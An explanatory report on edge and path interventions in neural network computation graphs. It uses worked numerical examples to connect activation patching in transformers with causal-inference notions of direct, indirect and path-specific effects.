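# Edge and path interventions in neural network computation graphs

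## Background: why changing a value changes every use of it

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate values, most of which feed several later computations. In an edge intervention, a researcher changes one of these values during a run, but for only one later computation. In a path intervention, the change travels only along one chosen route through the network. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. The older experiment replaces the value for every later computation that uses it. This shows whether the value affects the output, but not which of those computations made the difference.

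Many explanations of network behaviour are claims about how components are connected, and for those the difference matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that are easy to confuse. In one, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also receives A's value and boosts or cancels the signal. Replacing the value of either A or B changes the output in both arrangements.

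### Nodes, edges and paths

A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles that shows which computed values feed which later computations. A node is one computed value together with the function that computes it. An edge is one use of a value, running from the node that produces it to one input of a node that reads it. A path is a chain of edges from an earlier node to a later one. Because there are no cycles, the nodes can be ordered so that each comes after every node whose value it reads, and running the network means evaluating them in that order.

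Any network can be represented by more than one computation graph. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the nodes can be single additions and multiplications, which gives at least as many nodes as the network has parameters, or whole blocks of the architecture. The choice is a matter of convenience when running the network, but it determines which parts of the computation an experimenter can refer to.

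A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It comes from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, and has two layers, f0 and f1, each with a skip connection, which carries the layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output:

A = f0(x) + x
Y = f1(A) + A

The original does not specify the two layer functions, so let f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = a². The graph has five nodes (x, f0, A, f1 and Y) and six edges: x feeds f0 and A, f0 feeds A, A feeds f1 and Y, and f1 feeds Y. There are two paths from x to A and two from A to Y, so there are four paths from the input x to the output Y.

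On the input x = 1, f0 returns 2, A is 3, f1 returns 9, and the output Y is 12.

### Patching the node and patching one use

To find out what A contributes, an experimenter needs something to put in its place. The usual source is a second run of the same network. The reference input is the one whose behaviour the experimenter wants to explain, and the counterfactual input supplies the replacement values. Patching means replacing a value during a run on the reference input with the value it takes in the other run. (Some studies insert a zero or an average over many inputs instead.)

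Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure for a language model. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one internal value with the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every value of interest. The choice of the second prompt determines which components the procedure can find. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that only registers the language has the same value in both runs, and overwriting it has no effect. If the second prompt were the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the same procedure would locate the parts that deal with language.

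In the small network, let the reference input be x = 1 and the counterfactual input be x = 2. When x = 2, A is 6, f1 returns 36, and the output is 42. An experimenter can replace 3 with 6 in three ways.

| Where 6 replaces 3 | Input of f1 | Output of f1 | A as added in Y | Y | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nowhere (reference run) | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | – |
| at the node A | 6 | 36 | 6 | 42 | +30 |
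| only where f1 reads A | 6 | 36 | 3 | 39 | +27 |
| only where Y reads A | 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 | +3 |

The node result, 42, is the full counterfactual output. This was predictable from the graph alone, because every path from x to Y runs through A. The two single-use results add new information by showing that f1's use of A accounts for 27 of the total change of 30, and the direct use accounts for 3.

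Let a second network have g(a) = a² + a and output g(A), with no direct link from A to the output. It computes the same function as the first network, which has the direct link, and patching A again gives 42. No experiment on A as a whole can tell the two networks apart.

Li and Janson define patching a node as evaluating everything before it as usual, setting the node to the new value, and evaluating everything after it from the resulting inputs. To patch an edge, they evaluate everything before the destination node as usual, compute the destination with the new value as its input from that edge, and continue from there. They call patching an edge "more surgical". Setting all the edges that leave a node to the same value is equivalent to patching the node with that value.

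Under their definition, an edge patch changes what one destination receives along one edge, but everything that reads the destination then gets its new value. For example, if only the edge from x to f0 carries the counterfactual value, f0 returns 4 and A becomes 4 + 1 = 5. Both f1 and Y receive the 5, so the output is 25 + 5 = 30. To restrict the change beyond the destination, the experimenter has to specify a whole path.

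Changing a single use can also put the network in a state that no input could produce. In the run that gives 39, for example, f1 uses A = 6 while Y adds A = 3. Li and Janson warn that in real models, a replacement value that conflicts with what the rest of the network still carries can make later values incoherent. The output may then get worse for a reason unrelated to the information that the experimenter removed. Node patching has the same risk wherever other nodes carry related information, but an edge patch deliberately creates a conflict between uses of the same value.

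### When the uses interact

In the table, 27 and 3 add up to 30. It is tempting to take this for a general rule and to think of the node effect as a sum of shares, one for each use. The rule holds here because the output adds its two inputs. Suppose instead that the output multiplies them:

Y = f1(A) · A

The reference output is now 9 · 3 = 27. Patching the node gives 36 · 6 = 216, a change of 189. Patching only the use by f1 gives 36 · 3 = 108, a change of 81. Patching only the direct use gives 9 · 6 = 54, a change of 27. The two single-use changes sum to 108, which is 81 less than the change from patching the node.

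The missing part belongs to neither use. Write u for the output of f1 and v for the directly used A, with changes Δu = 27 and Δv = 3. Then

(u + Δu)(v + Δv) − uv = v·Δu + u·Δv + Δu·Δv = 81 + 27 + 81.

The last term exists only when both uses change together, and it equals the first only by coincidence. The use by f1 therefore has no single effect in this network. Its effect is 81 if the direct use keeps its old value, and 216 − 54 = 162 if the direct use already has the new one.

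For the same reason, the result depends on which input serves as the reference. If we start from x = 2 and take replacement values from x = 1, patching the use by f1 lowers the output from 216 to 54, a change of 162, compared with 81 in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. When a behaviour needs two components at once, as in an AND gate, copying the value of either one from a failing run into a working run (noising) breaks the behaviour, but copying either one alone from a working run into a failing run (denoising) doesn't restore it. When either component suffices, as in an OR gate, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

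The effects of patching each use of a value separately may also fail to add up when the output is a plain sum. In the original network, Y = f1(A) + A, x is used by both f0 and A. Patching the edge from x to f0 gave an output of 30, a change of 18. Patching the edge from x to A gives A = 2 + 2 = 4 and an output of 16 + 4 = 20, a change of 8. These changes total 26, but patching x itself changes the output by 30, because both changes are added into A, which f1 then squares. Single-use effects are sure to add up when the changes stay separate until they reach an operation that only adds, with nothing nonlinear after it, but this is rare in large networks.

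### Why the name of a node cannot pick out one use

Changing a value for only one of its uses is difficult partly because of how we name values. "A" refers to one value, and every computation that needs that value looks it up by that name. An instruction like "set A to 6" therefore can't limit the change to f1.

The same thing happens in software. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a toolkit called torch.fx that turns a network into an explicit graph that a programmer can edit. The documentation, PyTorch's *torch.fx*, includes a short program that runs such a graph one node at a time. The program stores each node's result in a table under the node's name and looks up each node's inputs there by name. If a programmer overwrites the entry for A, every later node that uses A gets the new value.

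The toolkit therefore has separate commands for separate kinds of change. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.fx.node*, the method `replace_all_uses_with` belongs to the node that produces a value and redirects every use of it. The method `replace_input_with` belongs to a node that reads values, and it swaps one of that reader's inputs for another, without touching any other reader. In the small network, with a second graph input `a2` that holds the counterfactual value 6, and with each line applied to a fresh copy of the graph, this gives:

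```
# a = f0(x) + x        b = f1(a)        y = b + a

a.replace_all_uses_with(a2)    # f1 and the final sum receive 6:  42
b.replace_input_with(a, a2)    # only f1 receives 6:              39
y.replace_input_with(a, a2)    # only the final sum receives 6:   15
```

These commands edit the program, whereas patching in the usual sense changes one run of it. The addressing problem is the same.

An example in the documentation inserts a new operation, a relu (which sets negative numbers to zero), that reads an existing `node`. The next line calls `replace_all_uses_with` on `node`, so that everything that used the old value will use the relu's result. But the relu also uses the old value. Going by the source code, the call therefore redirects the relu's input to its own output, creating an unintended cycle in the graph. The method takes an optional filter that decides for each reader whether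 the change applies, and a filter that exempts the relu fixes the example.

One way around the problem is to patch a node other than A. This works for the use of A by f1, where replacing f1's output of 9 with 36 changes Y to 39. But it works only because A is the only input to f1 and Y is the only node that uses f1's output. If f1 had a second input that also differed between the two runs, its counterfactual output would reflect both differences. This method can't change the direct use of A by Y, because there is no node between them to patch.

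The second way is to change the graph by adding two nodes that copy A, with f1 reading one copy and Y reading the other, so that each use of A has its own node. This always works, so the limit comes from the experimenter's choice of graph. Every edge intervention is a node intervention in a graph with more nodes, and referring to edges avoids having to draw the copies.

### When source and destination are not enough

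So far we have identified each edge by the node that produces the value and the node that reads it. If one node reads the same value twice, this doesn't distinguish the two edges.

Since a² is a · a, the graph could represent f1 as a multiplication whose two inputs both come from A. Changing only the first input to 6 makes the product 6 · 3 = 18 and the output 18 + 3 = 21. Changing both inputs to 6 makes the output 39, as before. "The use of A by f1" could describe either experiment, so the address of an edge has to specify which of the two inputs, called input slots, it feeds. Li and Janson write an edge as a triple, (source, destination, slot), where the slot is the number of the input that the value fills.

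The same refinement is necessary in torch.fx. Each node keeps a list of the nodes that read it, but according to a comment in the PyTorch source, one entry may stand for several uses. For example, the node for `x + x` appears once in x's list but uses x twice. `replace_input_with` changes all instances of the old input, so applying it to the multiplication gives 39. To get 21, a programmer has to call `update_arg`, which takes the argument's position as well as its new value.

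Multiplication gives the same result whichever slot receives the 6, because 6 · 3 equals 3 · 6. In the networks that most of this research studies, however, a node's slots have different roles.

### The transformer as a computation graph

Those networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on it keeps one running sum of vectors at each token position. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. In a model such as GPT-2, a layer does this in two steps:

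stream after the attention step = stream before the layer + the outputs of the layer's attention heads
stream after the layer = stream after the attention step + the output of the layer's MLP

After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, which gives one score per position. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, averages the value vectors with those weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes.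 The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

Query, key and value are three input slots of one node, and all three read the same stream. An earlier component can matter for one and be irrelevant to the others. The standard example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated phrase. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it raises the probability of "athan". In the simplest account, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test, an earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head uses that mark in its keys to find the position after the earlier "N", and its values carry the token found there. Replacing the earlier head's output in all three slots could not confirm this account, because it would alter the search and the copied content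 together. When a component feeds both query and key, the two are multiplied, so the effects of the two uses interact, as the uses of A did in the product.

If the residual stream after each layer is drawn as a node, every later component receives all earlier outputs through that node, and no edge runs directly from an individual earlier component to a later one. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can instead write out its terms, so that each head and MLP takes the embedding and the output of every earlier head and MLP as separate inputs. Li and Janson call this the residual rewrite. It doesn't change what the model computes, and it connects each earlier component to each later one by at least one edge.

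Patching such an edge takes little more than a subtraction and an addition: remove the sender's usual contribution from what the receiver reads, and add the counterfactual one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the general rule for any number of edges at once. The input to a node v is the sum, over all edges from earlier nodes u, of

i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)

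where i is 1 for an edge that stays as it is and 0 for an edge that the experimenter patches, and z′(u) is the output of u on the counterfactual input. They add in a footnote that z(u) is the output of u in the current run. If a patch further upstream has already altered u, then the untouched edges that leave u carry the altered value.

The terms of the sum are separate only until layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a head or an MLP uses it. Replacing one term changes the size of the whole sum, so it also changes the scale at which the receiver gets all the other terms, usually by a little.

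### How many nodes, edges and paths

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test subject for these methods. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Count a component once, whatever the number of tokens it handles, and the graph contains 1 embedding, 12 · 12 = 144 heads and 12 MLPs. That makes 157 nodes that write to the stream. The output is one more node, which only reads. (Li and Janson print a total of 156 nodes, but their own formula, 12 · 13 + 2, gives 158.)

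We can count the edges by going through the readers layer by layer. A head in layer i reads from the embedding and the 13 components of each earlier layer, which is 1 + 13(i − 1) = 13i − 12 writers, and it reads each of them in three slots. The MLP in layer i reads once from each of 13i writers, which are the same ones plus the 12 heads of its own layer. The output reads from the embedding and every component in every layer.

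| Reader | Incoming edges in layer i | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the 12 attention heads | 12 · 3 · (13i − 12) | 36 | 5,184 | 31,320 |
| the MLP | 13i | 13 | 156 | 1,014 |
| the output | – | – | – | 157 |

The total is 32,491, which Hanna and colleagues also report. Li and Janson reach it by another grouping: 28,512 edges between two heads, 3,744 between a head and either the embedding or an MLP, 78 among the embedding and the MLPs, and 157 into the output. If each head had a single input for each earlier writer, instead of one per slot, there would be 11,611 edges. Other studies report different totals for the same model because they draw its graph differently. Some treat the query, key and value of each head as separate nodes, which adds edges from those nodes to the head. Li and Janson regard these edges as placeholders, since removing one amounts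 to removing the whole head.

Paths are far more numerous. Let S be the number of paths that lead from the embedding to any writer so far, the embedding itself included, so that S starts at 1. Each head in the next layer extends every one of these paths through each of its three slots, which creates 3S new paths per head and 36S for the 12 heads. With the old ones, that makes 37S. The MLP reads every writer once and so extends all 37S paths, for a total of 74S. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by

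(1 + 12 · 3) · (1 + 1) = 74,

and the output, which reads every writer once, adds no further factor. After 12 layers there are 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths from input to output.

These three counts determine which experiments are practical. Patching 157 nodes one at a time takes only 157 runs for each pair of inputs. Patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow but possible on a model of this size, and later methods are faster because they estimate the effects from gradients. Because uses interact, though, the effects of single edges don't determine what happens when two edges change together, and there are about 528 million pairs. Testing every path would take about 850 million years at a million runs per second, so researchers need a reason to choose the paths they test.

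## Node, edge and path interventions in causal inference, 2001–2020

The idea of changing a value along only one path comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone changed a variable, such as the dose of a drug. Its graphs are usually small enough for a researcher to list every path. But researchers don't know the functions that connect the variables, and they can't test two doses on the same patient under identical conditions.

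### Direct and indirect effects

In the 2001 conference paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (online since 2013), Pearl discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Pearl asks how much the drug affects the disease by itself.

A trial could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare outcomes with and without the drug. Pearl calls the difference in outcomes the controlled direct effect. There is one such effect for every aspirin dose, and measuring it takes only node interventions, on the drug and on the aspirin. The natural direct effect instead holds each patient's aspirin at the amount that patient would take without the drug. The two effects can differ sharply if, for example, a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin.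 The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at zero, but the controlled direct effect at a dose where the drug works is not.

Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding a variable fixed blocks only the paths that pass through it, and the direct path from drug to disease has no intermediate variable to hold fixed. Pearl therefore withholds the drug and gives the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. Any change in the patient's condition is then due to the aspirin.

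To write this down, let a be the reference level of the treatment and a′ the changed level. M(a) is the value of the mediator (here the aspirin) when the treatment is a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when the treatment is a and the mediator is m. Then Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome when the treatment has the value a′ for the outcome and the value a for the mediator. Statisticians call such an expression a nested counterfactual. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace the idea to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland. For one patient, the two effects are

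natural direct effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a)
natural indirect effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a)

and for a population they are the averages of these differences.

Both effects already appeared in the small network, with A as the treatment, at levels 3 and 6, and f1 as the mediator. Patching A only in the input to f1 gives the natural indirect effect, Y(3, M(6)) − Y(3) = 27. Patching only the other use of A gives the natural direct effect, Y(6, M(3)) − Y(3) = 3.

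In the version of the network that multiplies its two inputs, the natural direct effect is 27 and the natural indirect effect is 81, but the total effect is 189. Steen and Vansteelandt describe two ways to account for the remaining 81. One is to measure the indirect effect with the direct path held at a′ instead of a, as Y(a′) − Y(a′, M(a)). This gives the 162 found earlier, which adds up to 189 with the direct effect of 27. They also call this version the "natural indirect effect", so an author who uses the term could mean either quantity. The other way is to report the remaining 81 separately, as a mediated interactive effect. Both decompositions are exact for any functions, because Y(a′, M(a′)) equals Y(a′). The patient who needs the drug and aspirin together is an extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero and the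 whole effect is interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda use this same case, an AND gate, to explain patching.

### Effects along chosen edges

With several mediators, there are more ways to divide the paths than direct against indirect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, study effects along any chosen set of edges. Their definition, which they credit to Pearl's earlier paper, begins by dividing the edges of the graph into open ones and blocked ones. It then works in two steps:

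1. Set the treatment to its reference level in the original model and note the value of every node.
2. Build a modified model in which each node computes its usual function, except that every input arriving over a blocked edge keeps its value from step 1.

The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in the modified model, that is, the outcome at the changed level minus the outcome at the reference level. In symbols, the modified function of a node is

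f_g(open inputs, u) = f(open inputs, blocked inputs at their reference values, u),

where u stands for the background factors of one individual.

In the small network, blocking the edge from A to Y turns the last line into Y = f1(A) + 3, and the effect is again 27.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, and headaches, which are treated with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly could ask how AZT would affect survival if the antibiotics behaved as they would without AZT and everything else responded to AZT as usual, and compare this with the total effect. This means blocking only the edge from antibiotics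 to survival. The resulting effect is neither the direct nor the indirect effect of AZT.

### The recanting witness

Defining an effect doesn't guarantee that it can be measured. Statisticians call an effect identifiable if the available data and the model's assumptions determine a single value for it. Avin and colleagues assume access to the results of every experiment that sets any of the variables to any values. Even with all these results, the effect in the antibiotics question isn't identifiable, although the corresponding effect for painkillers is.

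The difference appears when we try to move the blocks towards the treatment. If every edge that leaves a node is blocked, we can block the edges that enter it instead without changing the outcome. Painkillers affect only survival, so we can move the block on that edge to the edge from headaches to painkillers. Headaches affect only painkillers, so we can move it again, to the edge from AZT to headaches. Now the only blocked edge leaves the treatment, and we are asking what happens if a patient receives AZT for every purpose except causing headaches.

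For antibiotics, the block moves up to the edge from pneumonia to antibiotics but no further, because pneumonia also affects survival directly through an open edge. Survival must depend on the pneumonia the patient would have with AZT, while the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia the same patient would have without AZT.

In general, the effect is not identifiable if an open path leads from the treatment to another node, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from that node to the outcome. Avin and colleagues call such a node a recanting witness because it resembles a witness who changes their story. On one path it has the value it would have if the patient had taken the drug, and on another the value it would have if the patient had not. If there is no recanting witness, the effect is identifiable, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one variable.

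Their proof constructs two models that no experiment can tell apart. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and a symptom is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Type of patient | Population 1, untreated | Population 1, treated | Population 2, untreated | Population 2, treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

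In both populations, two thirds of untreated patients have the symptom, and one third of treated patients do. Suppose the symptom affects the outcome by two routes, and we block one so that one carries the treated value and the other the untreated value. The outcome always occurs if either route carries a 1, and occurs half the time otherwise. In population 1, every patient has a 1 for at least one of the two values, so the outcome always occurs. In population 2, the third type has a 0 for both, so the outcome occurs with probability 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6. The path-specific effect therefore depends on how treated and untreated values are paired within each patient, but an experiment can measure only one of the two per patient.

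Recanting witnesses also occur in ordinary studies. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss JOBS II, a trial that invited 1,249 randomly chosen job seekers to workshops on job search and sent a booklet of tips to another 552. Researchers might ask how much of the workshops' effect on depression comes from finding a job. In the graph Steen and Vansteelandt consider, the workshops also raise participants' self-confidence, which helps them find work and may improve their mental health in other ways. Confidence is therefore a recanting witness by the condition above, so under that graph researchers can't answer the question from the trial, however many people take part. They can still identify a narrower effect, under strong independence assumptions, that runs from the workshops to employment to depression without passing through confidence.

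### A hierarchy of interventions

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines node, edge and path interventions by the same kind of recursion. We compute the outcome from the values of its inputs, compute those from the values of their own inputs, and so on, until we reach values that the intervention sets or nodes that it doesn't affect.

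A node intervention is a list of nodes with a value for each. When we compute a node V, any input on the list has its listed value, and any other input has the value it would take under the same intervention. An edge intervention lists edges instead. When we compute V, an input whose edge into V is on the list has the value listed for that edge, and any other input has the value it would take under the same edge intervention. One node can therefore have different values on different outgoing edges. The nested counterfactual Y(a′, M(a)) is an edge intervention that assigns a′ to the edge from the treatment to the outcome Y and a to the edge from the treatment to the mediator M.

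A path intervention assigns a value to the start of a path, for the purposes of that path only. The value that V receives from an input W now depends on how W's value will travel onwards, so the recursion has to keep track of the route. When V reads W, the rules are:

- If the edge from W to V is itself a listed path, V receives the value listed for it.
- If a longer listed path ends with the edge from W to V, we remove that edge and use the shortened path when we compute W.
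- If a listed path goes through W but doesn't end with the edge from W to V, we ignore it in this computation of W.

All other listed paths stay as they are. In the small network, take the reference input x = 1 and assign x = 2 to the single path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y:

```
f0, on the way to f1      = 2 · 2     = 4
A, as f1 receives it      = 4 + 1     = 5
f1                        = 5 · 5     = 25
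A, as Y receives it       = 2 + 1     = 3
Y                         = 25 + 3    = 28
```

The path contributes a change of 16. The edge patch from x to f0 gave 30, a change of 18, because it also let the new value of A reach Y directly.

The recursion gives a definite answer only if the set of paths is proper, meaning that no path in it is a prefix of another. Suppose we assign x = 2 to the path x → f0 → A and x = 1 to the path x → f0 → A → Y. The first assignment sets f0's contribution to A using x = 2 wherever A is used, including in computing Y. The second sets the same contribution using x = 1, but only when computing Y. The two assignments conflict, so the value of Y is undefined. A set containing a single path is always proper, and so is any set of edges.

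Every node intervention is also an edge intervention on all of the node's outgoing edges, as Li and Janson note for patching. Every edge intervention is also a path intervention, because we can give the edge's value to all the paths that start with that edge and lead to the outcome. An edge intervention amounts to a node intervention only when it is node consistent, meaning that, for each node it touches, it gives the same value to all the outgoing edges that can still influence the outcome. Setting one of these edges to a and another to a′ breaks node consistency, and so does setting only one of two such edges.

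Edge consistency, the corresponding condition for paths, requires all relevant paths that share a first edge to carry the same value. The intervention that gave 28 violates this condition because two paths begin with the edge from x to f0, and only the one through f1 carries the new value. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe the recanting witness as a special case of this violation.

### Single-world and multiple-worlds models

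Which interventions are identifiable depends on what a researcher assumes. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen compare two causal models for the same graph. The single-world model, due to Robins, assumes independence only among values that could occur together under one set of interventions, which a randomised experiment can in principle test. The multiple-worlds model, due to Pearl, also assumes independence between values under conflicting interventions. In the aspirin example, it assumes that the amount of aspirin a patient would take if untreated is independent of how that patient would fare if treated and given a fixed dose. No ordinary trial can test this, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

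With no hidden variables, their results for data on the whole population are as follows.

| Intervention | Single-world model | Multiple-worlds model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| node | identifiable | identifiable |
| edge | only if node consistent | identifiable |
| path | only if it reduces to a node intervention | only if edge consistent |

The exception is a linear model with independent, normally distributed errors, in which every path intervention is identifiable. These assumptions are strong enough to determine even how one individual's responses to two treatments are related.

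The extra independence assumption can fail without the data showing it. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) construct an example about river blindness in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, first posted in 2020. Some people join a trial that randomly assigns the drug ivermectin, while others outside it decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Only trial participants can visit a clinic that treats a harmful side effect of the drug. People's willingness to accept medical care also varies, and nobody records it.

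Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on eyesight, because there is no clinic. Inside the trial, chance decides who takes the drug, and willingness affects eyesight through use of the clinic. Within either group, drug use and eyesight have no hidden common cause. But the natural direct effect of joining the trial combines the drug choice a person would make outside the trial with the eyesight the same person would have inside it, and willingness affects both. An analyst who recorded only participation, drug use and eyesight would get a wrong answer from the usual formula, and even a new experiment that randomised both participation and the drug wouldn't reveal the error. Without the assumption, such data give only upper and lower bounds on the effect.

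### Splitting the treatment into components

Robins and colleagues avoid combining two worlds by changing the graph, an idea they develop from Robins and Richardson (2010). In their main example, a trial in which some smokers quit, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure, and the outcome is a heart attack. The natural direct effect involves Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have as non-smokers.

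Now divide smoking into two components, nicotine (N) and everything else in the cigarette (O). Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the other components don't affect blood pressure. Then

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(N = 0, O = 1).

The left side contains two incompatible levels of one treatment. The right side describes people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, and a trial can assign people to do that. Existing data contain no such people, because smokers get both components and non-smokers get neither. If no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and heart attacks, the expected outcome can still be calculated from the old trial:

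Σₘ E[Y | smokers with M = m] · P(M = m | non-smokers).

The calculation takes the average outcome among smokers at each blood pressure level and weights it by how common that level is among those who quit. If a later trial with nicotine-free cigarettes gave a different average, it would refute the assumptions behind the calculation.

In the general construction, called the edge-expanded graph, each edge from the treatment to a node C is replaced by two, one from the treatment to a new component and one from that component to C. In ordinary data, every component has the same value as the treatment. Setting the components separately is a set of node interventions on the expanded graph, which reproduce the edge interventions on the original graph. Giving f1 and Y their own copies of A in the background section did the same thing.

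Pearl had already remarked that extra variables could represent the blocking of a path, but he called the technique unnatural and presented his definitions as a way to avoid it. Robins and colleagues argue that the extra variables give the effect its empirical meaning, provided that the components are real and someone could intervene on them. They concede that this condition is unlikely to hold when a treatment affects many things directly, because each would need a separate component. Splitting the treatment also doesn't remove a recanting witness. In the JOBS II graph, confidence would still need to have its value with the workshops on one route and its value without them on another.

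### Why identification is not the obstacle in a network

Patching A for f1 but not for Y makes A a recanting witness, because x reaches A over open edges and A reaches Y both over an open path through f1 and over a blocked direct edge. If the graph described patients, its functions were unknown, and differences between individuals were unrecorded, then in general no population data could determine this effect, even data from experiments on x, f0, A and f1.

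Setting the edge from A to f1 to the constant 6 for every unit would be easier, because it is an edge intervention and the multiple-worlds model identifies it. Patching instead sets the edge to the value that A takes for each unit under the counterfactual input, while Y still receives the value that A takes for the same unit under the reference input. This requires both columns of the table of patient types.

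An experimenter can observe the same neural network under both treatments. Robins and colleagues describe how one would directly measure a nested counterfactual: give a subject one treatment and record the mediator, then give the same subject the other treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. They add that the first assignment usually rules out the second, except in rare cases where a patient can go through both treatments in turn. For a network, this is the ordinary patching procedure. The experimenter knows every function, and one run does not affect the next. If a run uses random numbers, the experimenter can reuse them to keep the background factors the same. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen write that nobody can generally observe one unit under conflicting treatments, but they name logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception.

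The experimenter can therefore calculate a path-specific effect for a given pair of inputs without the independence assumptions of either causal model, and can average the calculated effects over many pairs. The experimenter also doesn't need to find the equivalent of a nicotine-free cigarette, because a program can give each computation that uses a value its own copy. In the smoking example, the components had to correspond to something in the world, and a trial could show that they didn't. Copies inside a program fit the expanded graph by construction, so there is no equivalent test, but experiments are still needed to determine whether mixing values from different inputs gives misleading results.

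Path interventions do require more computation in a network. In the run that gave 28, f1 received A = 5 and Y received A = 3, so the program has to compute A separately for each route instead of evaluating each node once and storing a single result.

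## The first path patching in language models, 2020–2022

With a language model, an experimenter can run both halves of Pearl's nested counterfactual on the same sentence. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) did this to find the parts of GPT-2 that produce gender bias. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

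They then treated single neurons as mediators. To measure the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In this report's terms, the indirect effect is the result of patching a node.

They tested attention heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", then changed "she" to "he". The mediator was the head's attention weights rather than its output, so the patch changed which words the head took information from but not the head's value vectors.

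In GPT-2 small, patching only 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and a greedy search picked its first six heads from just two middle layers. The sum of the heads' individual effects was also close to the effect of patching all heads together, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model and dataset. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

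These experiments could rank components but not show how they were connected. Like other node patches, they couldn't distinguish a head that writes to the output itself from one that only redirects another head that does. The direct effect doesn't help, because it includes all of the input's influence that bypasses the head. The near-additivity is some evidence against long chains, because if one head worked entirely by changing another's attention weights, the sum would count the same change twice. But a total over 144 heads doesn't show which pairs interact, and deviations in opposite directions can cancel.

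### A transformer as a sum over paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the routes through a transformer algebraically. To do this, they studied small attention-only models and ignored layer normalisation and bias terms.

Let t be the input tokens, E the embedding, and U the final map from the stream to the logits. Logits are the raw scores, one for each possible next token, that the model converts into probabilities. With no layers, the logits are U E t, so the model can predict each token only from the one before it.

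Now add a layer of attention heads. If a head's attention weights are fixed, its output is a linear function of the stream, which we can write as H. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream, so

logits = U (1 + Σ H) E t = U E t + Σ U H E t.

The 1 stands for the stream passing the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets turns a product of layers into a sum of paths. One path runs straight from the embedding to the logits, and each head adds one more, so 12 heads give 13 terms.

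For two layers, write H for a head in layer 1 and K for a head in layer 2:

logits = U (1 + Σ K)(1 + Σ H) E t
= U E t + Σ U H E t + Σ U K E t + Σ Σ U K H E t.

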